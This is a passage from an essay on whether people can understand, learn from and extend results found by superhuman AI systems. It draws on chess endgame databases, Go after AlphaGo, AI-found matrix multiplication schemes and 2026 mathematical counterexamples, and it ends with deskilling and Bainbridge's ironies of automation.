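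Critics reply that the backlog needn't last, because an AI system that can find a result could also rewrite it for people, as far as they can understand it. Leng's proof offers some support, since an AI model supplied a readable argument for a theorem that people had known only from a gigantic computer search. But the SAT solver that first proved the theorem couldn't have done this, because it worked by eliminating cases and had no simpler argument. Bessis also quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who studied AI models' answers to ten research problems in early 2026 and found that many correct answers were very hard to check, and that their main ideas were often completely unclear. Newer models may do better, especially if developers train them to, but a system that can find a solution can't necessarily explain it.

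### Can people understand anything that has an explanation?

The physicist David Deutsch sees no limit of the kind Conitzer describes. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that anyone can. Part of his case comes from computer science. Any ordinary computer can run any program, given enough time and memory, and a person with enough paper can carry out the same steps. A superintelligent system might think faster and remember more, but people can make up for that with better tools. On this view, people can in principle understand any explanation that a machine can.

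This argument doesn't show that people who can carry out a set of steps can also understand them. Someone could work through Thompson's evolutionary search or a SAT solver's million cases by hand and still have no idea why the result came out as it did. Deutsch knows that following instructions isn't understanding, and attributes understanding to people's ability to create new explanations. But mathematicians have proved that computers are universal in a precise sense, and nobody has proved anything similar about this ability. "In principle" also sets no time limit, so an explanation that took ten thousand years to learn would satisfy Deutsch, though it would be useless to a patient or an engineer.

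The two men also make different assumptions. Conitzer assumes that human brains stay roughly as they are and that people use AI only by talking to it. Deutsch allows people to extend their memory and speed without limit. Some of their disagreement would disappear if both said how much time and help a person could have.

Conitzer points out that someone could be confident that people will always be able to follow a superintelligent system's reasons only if they believed that nothing significant is fundamentally beyond what people can learn to understand. Deutsch believes this, but Conitzer sees no good reason to be confident in it. Bessis's critics can leave the question open, because they promise explanations only up to the limits of what people can absorb.

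People could follow an explanation of every significant solution only if each solution could be divided into pieces small enough for a person to grasp, with summaries that connect the pieces. Mathematicians have been good at finding such summaries, but they also tend to choose problems where they expect to find them. The number 7825 may have no such summary, though hardly anyone needs one. But a treatment for a disease could matter enormously and still have no explanation short enough for anyone to learn, if it worked through thousands of small interactions in the body, none of which doctors could ignore.

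## What people have learned from machines that outplay them

In the 1970s, programmers began to build tables that list the right move in every position of a simple chess ending, without explanations. Programs have since overtaken people at full games of chess and Go. Players have learned a lot from these programs, though less from the perfect tables than one might expect.

### Perfect play without reasons

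In 1977 Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories presented a chess program that played king and queen against king and rook. Thompson had no complete set of rules for this ending, so he made the computer work out what to do in each of its four million positions, as the AI researcher Donald Michie describes in *Human Window on the World* (1985). The computer worked backwards, first finding the positions that a player can win at once, then those from which a player can force one of these, and so on until it had dealt with every position. After that, the program only had to look up its moves.

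According to the textbooks, a queen beats a rook. The American grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could beat the program with the queen within fifty moves, the limit after which a defender can normally claim a draw. He could have won in 31 moves with perfect play, but he failed because the program defended in ways the textbooks didn't cover. He studied the ending, tried again, and captured the rook on the fiftieth move.

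Two bishops against a knight turned out to be much harder. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a defensive position for the knight, and for over a century players thought that a defender who reached it would draw. In 1983 a database by Thompson showed that the bishops generally win, though it can take them 66 moves. Players still did not know how to win the endgame.

Michie's group gave the database to John Roycroft, whom they considered the world's foremost endgame scholar. He could look up the best move in any position, but he had to work out the ideas behind the moves himself. After he had studied the ending, the group tested him. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, report that he was unable to master all of the ending but had achieved "at least partial mastery".

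The group then turned to an ending they thought even less accessible, queen against two bishops. They sent thirteen grandmasters a winning line of the greatest possible length and asked them to divide it into phases, which is close to testing whether they understood what each part was for. Only three replied, and all of them asked the researchers not to make their comments public, apparently because they weren't proud of their answers. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the complexity of the problem had awed the grandmasters, but the ten missing replies prove little, since busy people ignore a lot of letters.

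Larger databases have since produced even stranger play. One win takes more than 200 moves, and the Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé said that a grandmaster understands them no better than someone who learned chess yesterday.

### The human window

Michie thought that people struggled with the databases partly because of their form. Van Emden and Vellino's *From Chinese Room to Human Window* compares different ways to program a chess ending. One is to store a table with a move for every position, which takes a lot of memory but almost no calculation. Another is to store only the rules of chess and search through the possible continuations, which takes little memory but a lot of calculation. People can't follow either, because a table entry gives a move without showing how it helps to deliver checkmate, and nobody can repeat a search through millions of continuations.

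Other programs fall between these extremes. An expert can divide an ending into stages, each with a goal, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board. The program then searches only as far as the next goal. If there are three sensible moves at each turn, a search 20 turns ahead examines 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, lines of play, while four searches of five turns each examine only 4 × 3⁵, or 972.

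Michie called the middle region the *human window*. A program is inside it if a person could follow what the program does without memorising too much or calculating too far. In *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, Michie (1982) added intelligibility to the usual aims of machine learning, such as more accurate or cheaper information. He and Hayes-Michie considered it dangerous to automate tasks such as air-traffic control unless both computers and people could interpret the rules.

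Van Emden and Vellino argue that programs in the middle, between storing every position and searching every line, are also the most efficient, because those at the extremes need too much memory or processing. But looking for efficient programs won't necessarily give developers intelligible ones, because a program can be in the middle by their measure and still make no sense to anyone. Modern Go programs, for example, combine a moderate search with a neural network that rates positions, and nobody can read the reasons for a rating from the network.

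An intelligible program needs intermediate ideas, and at first people had to supply them. Stephen Muggleton, who worked with Michie, wrote a program called CIGOL that could invent simple ones. In one session a user gave it two illegal chess positions, both with a white rook on h1. The white king was on c4 and the black king on d5 in the first position, and they were on c5 and d6 in the second. CIGOL first proposed that every position with the rook on h1 and the kings on those two files was illegal. After the user rejected this, it proposed a new relation that held between 4 and 5 and between 5 and 6. It gave the relation the provisional name p39 and prompted the user for a better one, and the user typed "adjacent".

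CIGOL itself came up with the idea that the two kings may not stand next to each other, and a person only had to name it. Every chess player already knows this rule, but Michie hoped that similar programs would one day find ideas that no person had thought of and teach them to experts.

### Machines as teachers

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes three standards that Michie proposed in 1988 for programs that learn. *Weak* machine learning requires only that the program's predictions improve with more data. *Strong* machine learning also requires the program to state what it has learned in explicit symbols. *Ultra-strong* machine learning also requires it to teach people what it has learned, so that they perform better than they would by studying the data alone. This comparison is needed because people who look at enough examples often improve without any teaching.

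Muggleton and his colleagues made the third standard measurable. *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) gives their definition of a rule's comprehensibility, which is how accurately people, on average, classify randomly chosen new cases after studying the rule briefly and then having it taken away.

In 2018 Muggleton's team published the first experiment in which a program met the ultra-strong standard. Given only examples, participants couldn't reliably work out a rule about how objects were related, but those who saw the program's definition could apply it to new cases. Some ideas are apparently hard for people to discover but easy to use once stated, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to learn from a superhuman solver. However, the experiment tested only whether people could apply a definition, which they can do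 without knowing why it holds.

Explanations can also do harm. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, taught people strategies that a program had learned for noughts and crosses. Their first trials found no consistent effect, because most adults already played well and the explanations overwhelmed the schoolchildren. So the researchers disguised the game as one in which players took turns claiming nine territories on three islands. A player won by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The territories matched the squares of noughts and crosses, and the winning sets matched its lines.

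The program's rule for winning in two moves is short. In noughts and crosses terms, a player has a *pair* if two of their marks are in a line whose third square is empty. The rule is to make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none. The opponent can block only one, so you complete the other. To win in three moves, you first make a single pair that your opponent has to block, choosing one that lets you win in two after the block.

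The main comparison involved 58 people recruited online, all with middling scores on a first test. Everyone practised on similar positions and was told the right answers, but a randomly chosen half also saw explanations in words and pictures. The explanations made no clear difference on new positions that could be won in one move. People who had seen them did better on wins in two moves (p = 0.028) but worse on wins in three (p = 0.005). A cautious correction for making three comparisons requires p to be below about 0.017, and only the harmful effect meets that threshold.

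Ai and colleagues explain the results with what they call a *cognitive window*, meaning that an explanation helps only if it is simple enough to learn and makes the move easier to find than working it out from scratch. The explanation of how to win in one move saves no work, and the one for winning in three moves was too long to learn. Written answers suggested that the online participants could describe strategies made up of about two of the program's rules, and a small group of university students about four, but the strategy for winning in three moves had seven. No participant described that strategy well. A player who remembers half of it may well do worse than one who ignores it and looks at the board.

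This was one small experiment with a simple game. But if seven rules for a variant of noughts and crosses are too many for an hour's lesson, a full explanation of a strong chess program's move may well be too much. Teachers usually introduce such ideas in stages. In a 2023 experiment on sorting objects, Ai and others found that people learned better when the program's concepts came in order of increasing complexity.

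Large language models can write much more fluent explanations than Muggleton's programs. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) found that the language models' explanations still did not suffice to teach people a strategy for active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples to ask about. Newer models may do better, but their explanations should still be judged by whether people perform better afterwards, however clear people find them.

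### Learning from an opponent

Most chess players have learned from computers by playing against them, without any explanation. In a 2023 article, Fabian Gaessler and Henning Piezunka studied the chess computers that went on sale in the late 1970s and the 1980s. They compared players in Western countries with players in the Soviet bloc, most of whom could not get the machines until much later. They concluded that the machines helped players improve by substituting for human training partners, who were scarce in some places.

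The computers were an imperfect replacement for human opponents, because people who trained with them had less practice at exploiting the mistakes that humans characteristically make. These early machines were also much weaker than the best players, so the study provides little evidence about superhuman play. It does show that a machine can help people develop a skill without explaining anything, if they have to do the thinking themselves.

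### Go after AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in history, four games to one. Professionals soon began to copy moves their teachers would have scolded them for. One was invading the corner early, which most players had thought gave the opponent too much in return.

Minkyu Shin and colleagues (PNAS, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning, compared with the program's own choice. The quality of play had changed little for decades, then rose clearly after programs overtook people. Professionals also began to make more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and these new moves were more likely to be good than those made before superhuman programs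 arrived.

The study had no control group, since every professional could learn from the programs. But such a sudden rise after 65 fairly flat years is hard to explain any other way. A subtler problem is that a program judged the moves. It may rate a move highly because the program can follow it up well, even if a person who played the move would soon go wrong. Programs also misjudge some positions, as KataGo's losses to the ring trick showed.

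A study by Sukwoong Choi and colleagues gives some reason to suspect that professionals might have got better simply by memorising the programs' moves. They looked at 749,190 professional moves from around the time a strong program became publicly available. Play improved most early in the game, where similar positions recur often and memory helps most. Younger players improved more than older ones. But the opening is also where people had been least certain what to do, so they may have had the most to learn there.

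Shin's data suggest that players learned more than a list of moves. According to an essay by Henrik Karlsson, about 40% of the improvement came from moves that players could have memorised from a program. The rest came from moves that differed from the program's but were still better than the ones people used to make. Memorisation alone would not explain that part of the improvement. Players seem to have learned something more general, such as a better sense of which areas of the board matter, though the figures can't show what it was or whether the players could have put it into words.

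Go professionals play better than their predecessors did, but even after years of learning from the strongest programs, they are still far behind them. The best professionals generally need a handicap of two or more stones to have a reasonable chance of winning.

Ordinary players don't automatically learn from the same tools. Christoph Riedl and Eric Bogert studied 52,000 people on an online chess site where players can ask a program to analyse their finished games. People asked for analysis much more often after a win than after a loss, even though analysing losses improved their later results and analysing wins made them worse. Stronger players were more likely to study their losses and gained more from the analysis, so the gap between strong and weak players widened. Access to analysis also made players more alike in what they specialised in.

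### Teaching four grandmasters

Jeannot points out that even the strongest grandmasters cannot always explain why a chess engine prefers one move to another. Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere (PNAS, 2025) tried to extract the ideas behind such moves from AlphaZero, which taught itself chess from the rules alone, and teach them to people.

AlphaZero's neural network represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for patterns in these numbers that distinguished the lines of play AlphaZero chose from those it considered and rejected, and treated each pattern as a possible concept. Many would have been familiar to any strong player, so the researchers compared AlphaZero's games with human ones and kept the patterns that human play did not seem to contain. They also tried to teach each concept to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, and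 discarded the concept if training on examples of it didn't help this version choose better moves in new positions.

Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts, saw AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles that used the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set, though some improved much more than others.

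This is the nearest anyone has come to Michie's ultra-strong standard with a superhuman program and expert pupils. But the study had only four pupils and no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's answers, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the puzzles, which were unlike normal chess problems. The grandmasters learned from examples with no explanation in words, so like Roycroft they had to find the idea for themselves. However, Schut's team had chosen examples that shared an idea, while Roycroft had a database of some 120 million entries and no guide to which ones belonged together.

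The study doesn't show whether the grandmasters could use the new ideas months later in their own games or pass them on to pupils. Both matter if people want to keep what they learned after the machine is gone.

### Why players bother to learn

Interest in chess has grown greatly since IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, although some people expected it to fade. The site Chess.com had more than 100 million registered members by the end of 2022, when any of them could have downloaded a program stronger than the world champion. People want to play against each other and watch other people play, just as they still run races although cars are faster.

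Lee Sedol, however, retired in 2019 and said that even if he became the best player in the world, there would be an entity he could not defeat. The popularity of chess also depends on keeping machines out of the games. Correspondence chess, which gives players days for each move, allows engines, and almost all games at the highest level are now draws. Players still work hard at choosing lines and directing the analysis, but this work rarely decides a game.

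Professional players have a strong reason to learn from machines, because over-the-board tournaments forbid outside help during play. An engineer who uses an AI system to design circuits has less reason to learn from it. She can usually use the system again next time, and her employer may object if she spends a month learning to work without it.

Players also get quick and reliable feedback. They can try their own move on the program, see at once how much worse it is, and look for the reason. The rules stay the same, so what a player learned from a program in 2017 is still useful today. Mathematicians have part of this advantage, since Lean immediately accepts or rejects a step. But Lean can't show whether a rejected step was nearly right, and a mathematician who has understood one proof may never meet another like it. A doctor learning from a machine's choice of treatment may have to wait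 five years to find out whether it worked, and even then can't go back and try a different one.

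## Adapting and improving what a machine has found

Mathematicians and programmers often want to change what a machine gives them, unlike chess players, who use a program's ideas in their next game and have little reason to change its moves. In October 2022 Google DeepMind announced that its AI system AlphaTensor had found record-breaking ways to multiply small tables of numbers. Within a week Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer, two mathematicians in Linz, had improved one of these methods.

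People can extend a machine's solution to different degrees. *Tidying* it makes it shorter or clearer without changing what it achieves. This hardly counts as extension by itself, but people often have to do it before they can do anything else with the solution. *Generalising* the solution makes it cover more cases, and *improving* it gives a better result, such as a faster algorithm. The most ambitious kind of extension is using the solution's idea on a different problem.

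### Saving one multiplication

A matrix is a table of numbers, and computers spend a lot of time multiplying matrices, for example when running AI models. The usual method for multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications, because each of the four numbers in the answer is a sum of two products. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. He multiplied sums and differences of the entries, then added and subtracted the seven products to get the four numbers in the answer.

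Strassen's method needs more additions, but it is faster for large matrices. A computer can cut a large matrix into four blocks and treat it as a 2 × 2 matrix of blocks. Multiplying two large blocks takes much longer than adding them, so avoiding one multiplication saves more time than the extra additions take. The computer can then multiply the blocks in the same way. For 4 × 4 matrices, two rounds take 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, ten rounds take about 282 million instead of 1.07 billion.

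AlphaTensor treated the search for such schemes as a game in which each move used one multiplication. It found a scheme for 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications and one for 5 × 5 matrices with 96, two fewer than the previous record. Both schemes work only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0.

Kauers and Moosbauer started from the 5 × 5 scheme and made small changes that kept it correct. Suppose a scheme uses the products ab and ac. It can use a(b + c) and ac instead, because

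ab = a(b + c) − ac.

The new scheme has as many multiplications as the old one. But after many such changes, one product may turn out to be a combination of others, so the scheme no longer needs it. They got down to 95 multiplications this way. By 2025 Moosbauer and Michael Poole had used a refined version of the method to find a 5 × 5 scheme with 93 multiplications that also works in ordinary arithmetic.

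In May 2025 DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to rewrite programs repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. One of these programs found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications. It was the first method to beat Strassen's 49 in ordinary arithmetic and still work when the entries are themselves matrices, called blocks. Abraham Waksman's 1970 method needs only 46, but it assumes that ab = ba, which is true of numbers but not of blocks. AlphaEvolve's method used complex numbers even when the matrices contained none. A few weeks later Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic removed the complex numbers with a change of coordinates. Their version works in any arithmetic that allows division by 2.

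None of these people needed to know why the machine's scheme worked. They relied heavily on computers but used their own methods. A scheme is a list of products that anyone can check with algebra, and the rules for changing one correct scheme into another apply no matter where the first one came from. So people can improve a solution they don't understand, if its form lets them check it and change it in this way.

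### A program and a proof

DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) returned its solutions as short programs. One addressed a problem that can be described with the card game Set. Each card has four features, each with three possible values, and the largest collection without a winning set of three has 20 cards. With eight features, the deck would have 6,561 cards, and the largest such collection known had 496 until FunSearch found one with 512.

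The programs were more useful than a list of cards because people could read them. In a related search, the researchers noticed that one program treated certain features as interchangeable. They then restricted FunSearch to solutions with this symmetry, which made the search much smaller, and it found better ones.

The Robbins problem had a more modest sequel. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether three rules were enough to give the whole ordinary algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Under two of the rules, the order and grouping of "or" don't matter. The other, writing + for "or" and n for "not", is

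n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x.

In October 1996 EQP, a theorem prover written by William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory, searched for about eight days and found a proof that the Robbins axioms are enough to define Boolean algebra. The proof has fewer than twenty lines, but some are long strings of nested brackets with no obvious purpose. Bernd Dahn published a version for human readers in 1998, and Louis Kauffman later wrote another that used nested boxes in place of brackets. People can follow these versions by hand, but the proof's central idea does not seem to have led to any important result on another subject.

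### Points at distance one

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid can give more. In a grid of points with whole-number coordinates, a point well inside the grid has sixteen others at a distance of √65, because 65 = 8² + 1² = 7² + 4². Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes that distance 1.

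The number 65 is 5 × 13. Multiplying it by another suitable prime, such as 17, doubles the number of neighbours from 16 to 32. But the grid has to be large enough for the longer distance, and suitable primes keep getting larger, so each doubling requires more points than the last. As a result, the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, and that for any fixed c above zero, no arrangement could have n^(1 + c) pairs once n was large enough.

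On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved this. In *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), the Fields Medalist Terence Tao gives a rough calculation that shows how. The points of a grid correspond to numbers of the form a + bi. Larger number systems have more independent parts, and mathematicians call the number of parts the degree, D. Suppose the construction multiplies together t primes of size about T. Then, very roughly, it needs T^(Dt/2) points, and each has 2^(Dt/2) neighbours at the right distance. With n points, that makes about

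n^(1 + log 2/log T) pairs.

Erdős kept D fixed and used more and more primes. This makes T grow, so the extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero. OpenAI's model kept the primes fixed and let D grow, so the extra term stays the same however many points there are. A rigorous proof also needs number systems that remain well behaved as D grows, and mathematicians had known how to build those since the 1960s.

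Tao uses the word *digestion* for simplifying a proof, reorganising it and extracting its ideas once it is known to be correct. Others had already done much of this for the unit distance proof. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) give a version that is a few pages long and somewhat more general than the model's. They write that the model's argument was, in retrospect, "unnecessarily subtle". It used many primes at once, and Will Sawin noticed after reading it that one was enough.

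Their version guaranteed only about n^(1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸) pairs, barely more than n. Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, sharpened every step and reached n^1.014. He suggested that a computer search for better parameters might help, and *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) followed that suggestion. By July the exponent was about 1.036, according to Tao. The best upper bound on the exponent is 4/3, from 1984, so there is still much room for improvement.

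AI systems also did some of the extending. Tao describes a construction, found with Anthropic's Mythos model, that gives fewer pairs than OpenAI's but needs less number theory. Reservoir, an index of Lean projects, lists a checked version of a one-page argument by Levent Alpöge that makes a similar trade-off. That argument still disproves the precise bound that Erdős proposed in 1946. Tao thinks people or machines could easily have found the Mythos construction first and OpenAI's later, as a refinement of it.

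### Sums and products

Adding every pair of numbers in the set {1, 2, 3, 4}, including each number with itself, gives 7 different sums, and multiplying the same pairs gives 9 different products. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} gives 10 sums and 7 products. Erdős conjectured that for a large set, at least one of the two counts must be close to the square of the set's size.

By the end of May, Bloom, Sawin and colleagues had disproved the sum-product conjecture for real numbers (*The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, 2026), though it may still be true for whole numbers. The unit distance result had inspired them to try number systems of growing degree. They used GPT-5.5 Pro as a sounding board early on, and it suggested a short argument that replaced a harder theorem. They say that otherwise the main ideas and all the writing were their own.

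In *Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields*, Bloom (2026) explains that both disproofs start with a small advantage and multiply it by working in many dimensions. His example is the set {0, 2, 3, 4, 7, 11, 12, 14}, which gives 26 different sums but only 25 differences. Lists of 100 numbers from this set, added or subtracted place by place, give 26¹⁰⁰ sums and 25¹⁰⁰ differences, or about fifty times as many sums as differences. The hard part is getting the same effect with points on a line or in a plane, which the number systems of growing degree make possible.

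A later paper, *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026), divided the work differently. The problem is to place n points in a square, each with a line through it, so that every point stays as far as possible from the other points' lines. The author had the idea of using number systems of high degree and expected a distance of about n^(−4/5). GPT-5.6 Pro then suggested a different set of points, which gave a larger distance, n^(−2/3), with the best possible exponent. The author credits this decisive idea entirely to the model.

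### A map that sends three points to one

Alpöge announced in an informal post on X on 19 July 2026 that the Jacobian conjecture was false. He had found a counterexample with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* takes its title from his post.

The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, one map turns (x, y) into (x + y², y), and subtracting y² from the first number undoes it. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks space near each point. If it is never zero, the map can't send two very close points to the same place. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether another polynomial map can always undo the first if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. Most mathematicians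 had come to call his question a conjecture.

Alpöge's map turns (x, y, z) into three numbers:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Anyone who knows some calculus can confirm this in an afternoon. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, also checked it in another proof assistant, Isabelle, within about a day.

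Like Cole's multiplication, the check left people wondering where the answer had come from, because nothing in the formulas showed it. The determinant could have had more than a thousand terms, and all but one had cancelled for no apparent reason. Two days later, Tao tried to explain as much of this as he could in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026).

Tao starts with school algebra. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) can be written as a linear polynomial times a quadratic one in three ways, because any of the three brackets can be the linear factor. So multiplication sends three different pairs to the same cubic. Doubling one factor and halving the other also leaves the product unchanged, but Tao adds a condition that rules this out. If the cubic changes very slightly, its roots also move only slightly, so it is still clear which one belonged to the linear factor.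 Multiplication is therefore a map that nobody can undo overall, although it never sends two very close pairs to the same cubic.

This is almost a counterexample, but the pairs have five coefficients between them and the map has to start from ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao imposes two conditions on the coefficients, which leave a three-dimensional surface. For most choices of the second condition, polynomials can't flatten that surface into ordinary space. For one special type they can, and the result is Alpöge's map, apart from trivial changes of variables. Tao proves this by calculation, but admits he has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it. He also says he used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm some of the calculations.

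Other mathematicians generalised the example almost at once. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) reports that Gallagher had an infinite family of counterexamples by 20 July, and that Speyer explained them on 23 July in terms of the tangent lines of a curve. Gao used that explanation to construct new kinds of counterexample in every dimension above three. *Alpöge's counterexample to the JC, Economic Stabilization, and Zhao's Vanishing Conjecture* (2026) cites counterexamples to two related problems, the Hessian conjecture and the Gaussian moments conjecture, both from July. *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026) confirms that the two-dimensional case of the Jacobian conjecture was still open in November.

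### Building on earlier work about fluids

In September 2026 Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released results on two relatives of the Navier–Stokes equations, one of them the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. According to RMF24's *AI pomogła zbliżyć się do rozwiązania słynnego problemu matematycznego*, they used AI models from both Anthropic and OpenAI to extend work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and two of their three results were formalized in Lean.

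Specialists could then discuss how far the method might go. Tao saw no fundamental obstacle to extending it to the Navier–Stokes equations, but Camilla Nobili of the University of Surrey thought repeating the same techniques would not be enough, because friction smooths a fluid's motion. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster claimed a proof that a fluid with friction can blow up with no outside force, the case most specialists care about. If the proof holds up, Tao's guess was right, but mathematicians have had little time to study it.

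OpenAI's own Navier–Stokes proof also appeared in September, and it depended on an artificial force. According to The Week's *Proof*, Buckmaster and Alpöge say it copied their unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. Whoever is right, people will find it harder to build on each other's ideas if they stop sharing unfinished work for fear that an AI company will finish it first.

### What makes a solution easy to extend

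It helped that the unit distance proof was short. Wang says that people might have been less willing to check the details if the digested version had been a bit longer. But the Robbins proof was even shorter and led to much less. Readers could not see an idea in it to reuse, whereas mathematicians can quickly try the unit distance proof's idea, "keep the primes fixed and let the degree grow", on other problems.

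Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist who also contributed to the *Remarks*, suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest list of hints that would let an expert rebuild it. For the unit distance proof, the first hints might be to look for a counterexample and to generalise Erdős's grid. Sawin suggested adding that the number systems should grow while the primes stay small. Gowers thinks the full list would be fairly short. A proof with a short list of hints should also be easy to extend, because people can apply the hints to the next problem. Nobody has such a list yet for the Riemann Hypothesis proof. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes Tao as saying of that proof that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did."

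It also matters whether specialists care. Senger (2026) released unfinished work, *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, because the disproof had revived interest in the subject. Melanie Matchett Wood, another contributor to the *Remarks*, believes that the same experts would have found the counterexample if somebody had brought them together to look for one. Jacob Tsimerman, who also contributed, had briefly tried and failed to construct one, but Wood had never heard of the problem, and most experts probably thought Erdős was right. Sawin adds that any single number system gives the same bound as Erdős's grid, so nothing suggested that changing the system would help.

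If Wood is right, the proof that people have extended most successfully was only slightly beyond their abilities, so it is a poor guide to what they could do with a solution far beyond them. The matrix schemes are better evidence in one respect, because people improved them without seeing any idea in them. But this was possible only because a set of simple rules turns any correct scheme into others, and most solutions have no similar rules.

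### Is this a passing phase?

Sceptics can reply that people won't go on extending AI results for long, because the next AI system will extend each one before people have finished reading it. Chess offers a precedent. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat grandmasters to win a tournament for teams of people and machines, but today a human partner adds very little to a strong engine. The minimal distance paper may be an early sign of the same change in mathematics, since the model's idea gave the best possible result, while the person's gave a good one.

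The record so far is mixed. AlphaEvolve only matched Moosbauer and Poole's 93 multiplications for 5 × 5 matrices. Sawin very quickly got a respectable exponent from OpenAI's proof, using mostly known techniques. Still, these cases are months or years old, and Gowers bets that AI mathematics isn't about to plateau. AI systems will probably soon do most of the generalising and record-breaking in areas where a computer can check the results.

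In *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less*, the economist Filipe Campante argues that human experts could still become more valuable. Campante describes an experiment in which some readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* had to tell real pictures from AI-generated ones. Afterwards they had less trust in the news on many platforms, including the *Süddeutsche*, but they visited its site more and were more likely to stay subscribers. Campante expects that if proofs become harder to understand, people will likewise value mathematicians who can explain them, even imperfectly. That depends on experts remaining better than AI systems at explaining proofs, and the experiment can't show that they will.

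Even if AI systems become faster at every grade of extension, people may have a reason to do some of it themselves. Two months after Alpöge's post, Arno van den Essen, who wrote a standard book on the Jacobian conjecture, published *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). The counterexample was already known and others had generalised it, but van den Essen was interested in how a person could have found one. An AI system could probably have written such a paper sooner, but a mathematician who works this out themselves has a better chance of finding the next counterexample without help.

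## How individuals lose skills, or never gain them

Van den Essen could work backwards from the Jacobian counterexample because he already knew the subject thoroughly. People who let AI systems do their mathematics may lose that kind of skill or never acquire it. *Deskilling* happens when experts stop practising and get worse. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* is named after the other problem, in which beginners never become good. These beginners may not know what they are missing because, unlike deskilled experts, they never learned what good work looks like.

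People also give up skills they no longer need. Hardly anyone can use a slide rule today, and engineers are no worse off, because a calculator is faster and rarely fails. Losing a skill does harm only if something still depends on it. A doctor who can't find a growth without AI will miss it when the system breaks down or fails to detect it. Heidari and Mohseni therefore count "capability retention" as part of a community's understanding, meaning that its members can still use the necessary skills without relying entirely on a particular AI system.

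### The person who takes over when the machine fails

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation makes people unable to do the job it gives them. She wrote about industrial plants and aircraft, where engineers automated whatever they could and left an operator to watch the machine and take over if it failed.

An operator usually takes over from an automated system when something has gone wrong, so she needs more skill than normal. But she has spent years watching and has had little practice. Experienced operators can bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while beginners overshoot and have to correct. An expert who has become rusty also overshoots, and then can't tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from her last adjustment.

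Knowledge also fades when people don't use it. Bainbridge illustrated this by asking readers to think of a subject they passed an exam in at school and hadn't thought about since. She doubted that operators could learn the job in a classroom, because people learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing what happens. The operators of her day had learned by running plants by hand, and she reported concern that the next generation would not have their skills.

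Monitoring an automated system is also hard, because even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the most spending on training.

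Her reasoning also suggests why reading a solution is a poor substitute for attempting one. A textbook shows only the steps that worked, but a student who tries the problem first also learns which tempting steps fail and how to tell that they have failed. The student will need this knowledge later to find mistakes in work by other people or AI systems.

### Doctors looking for polyps

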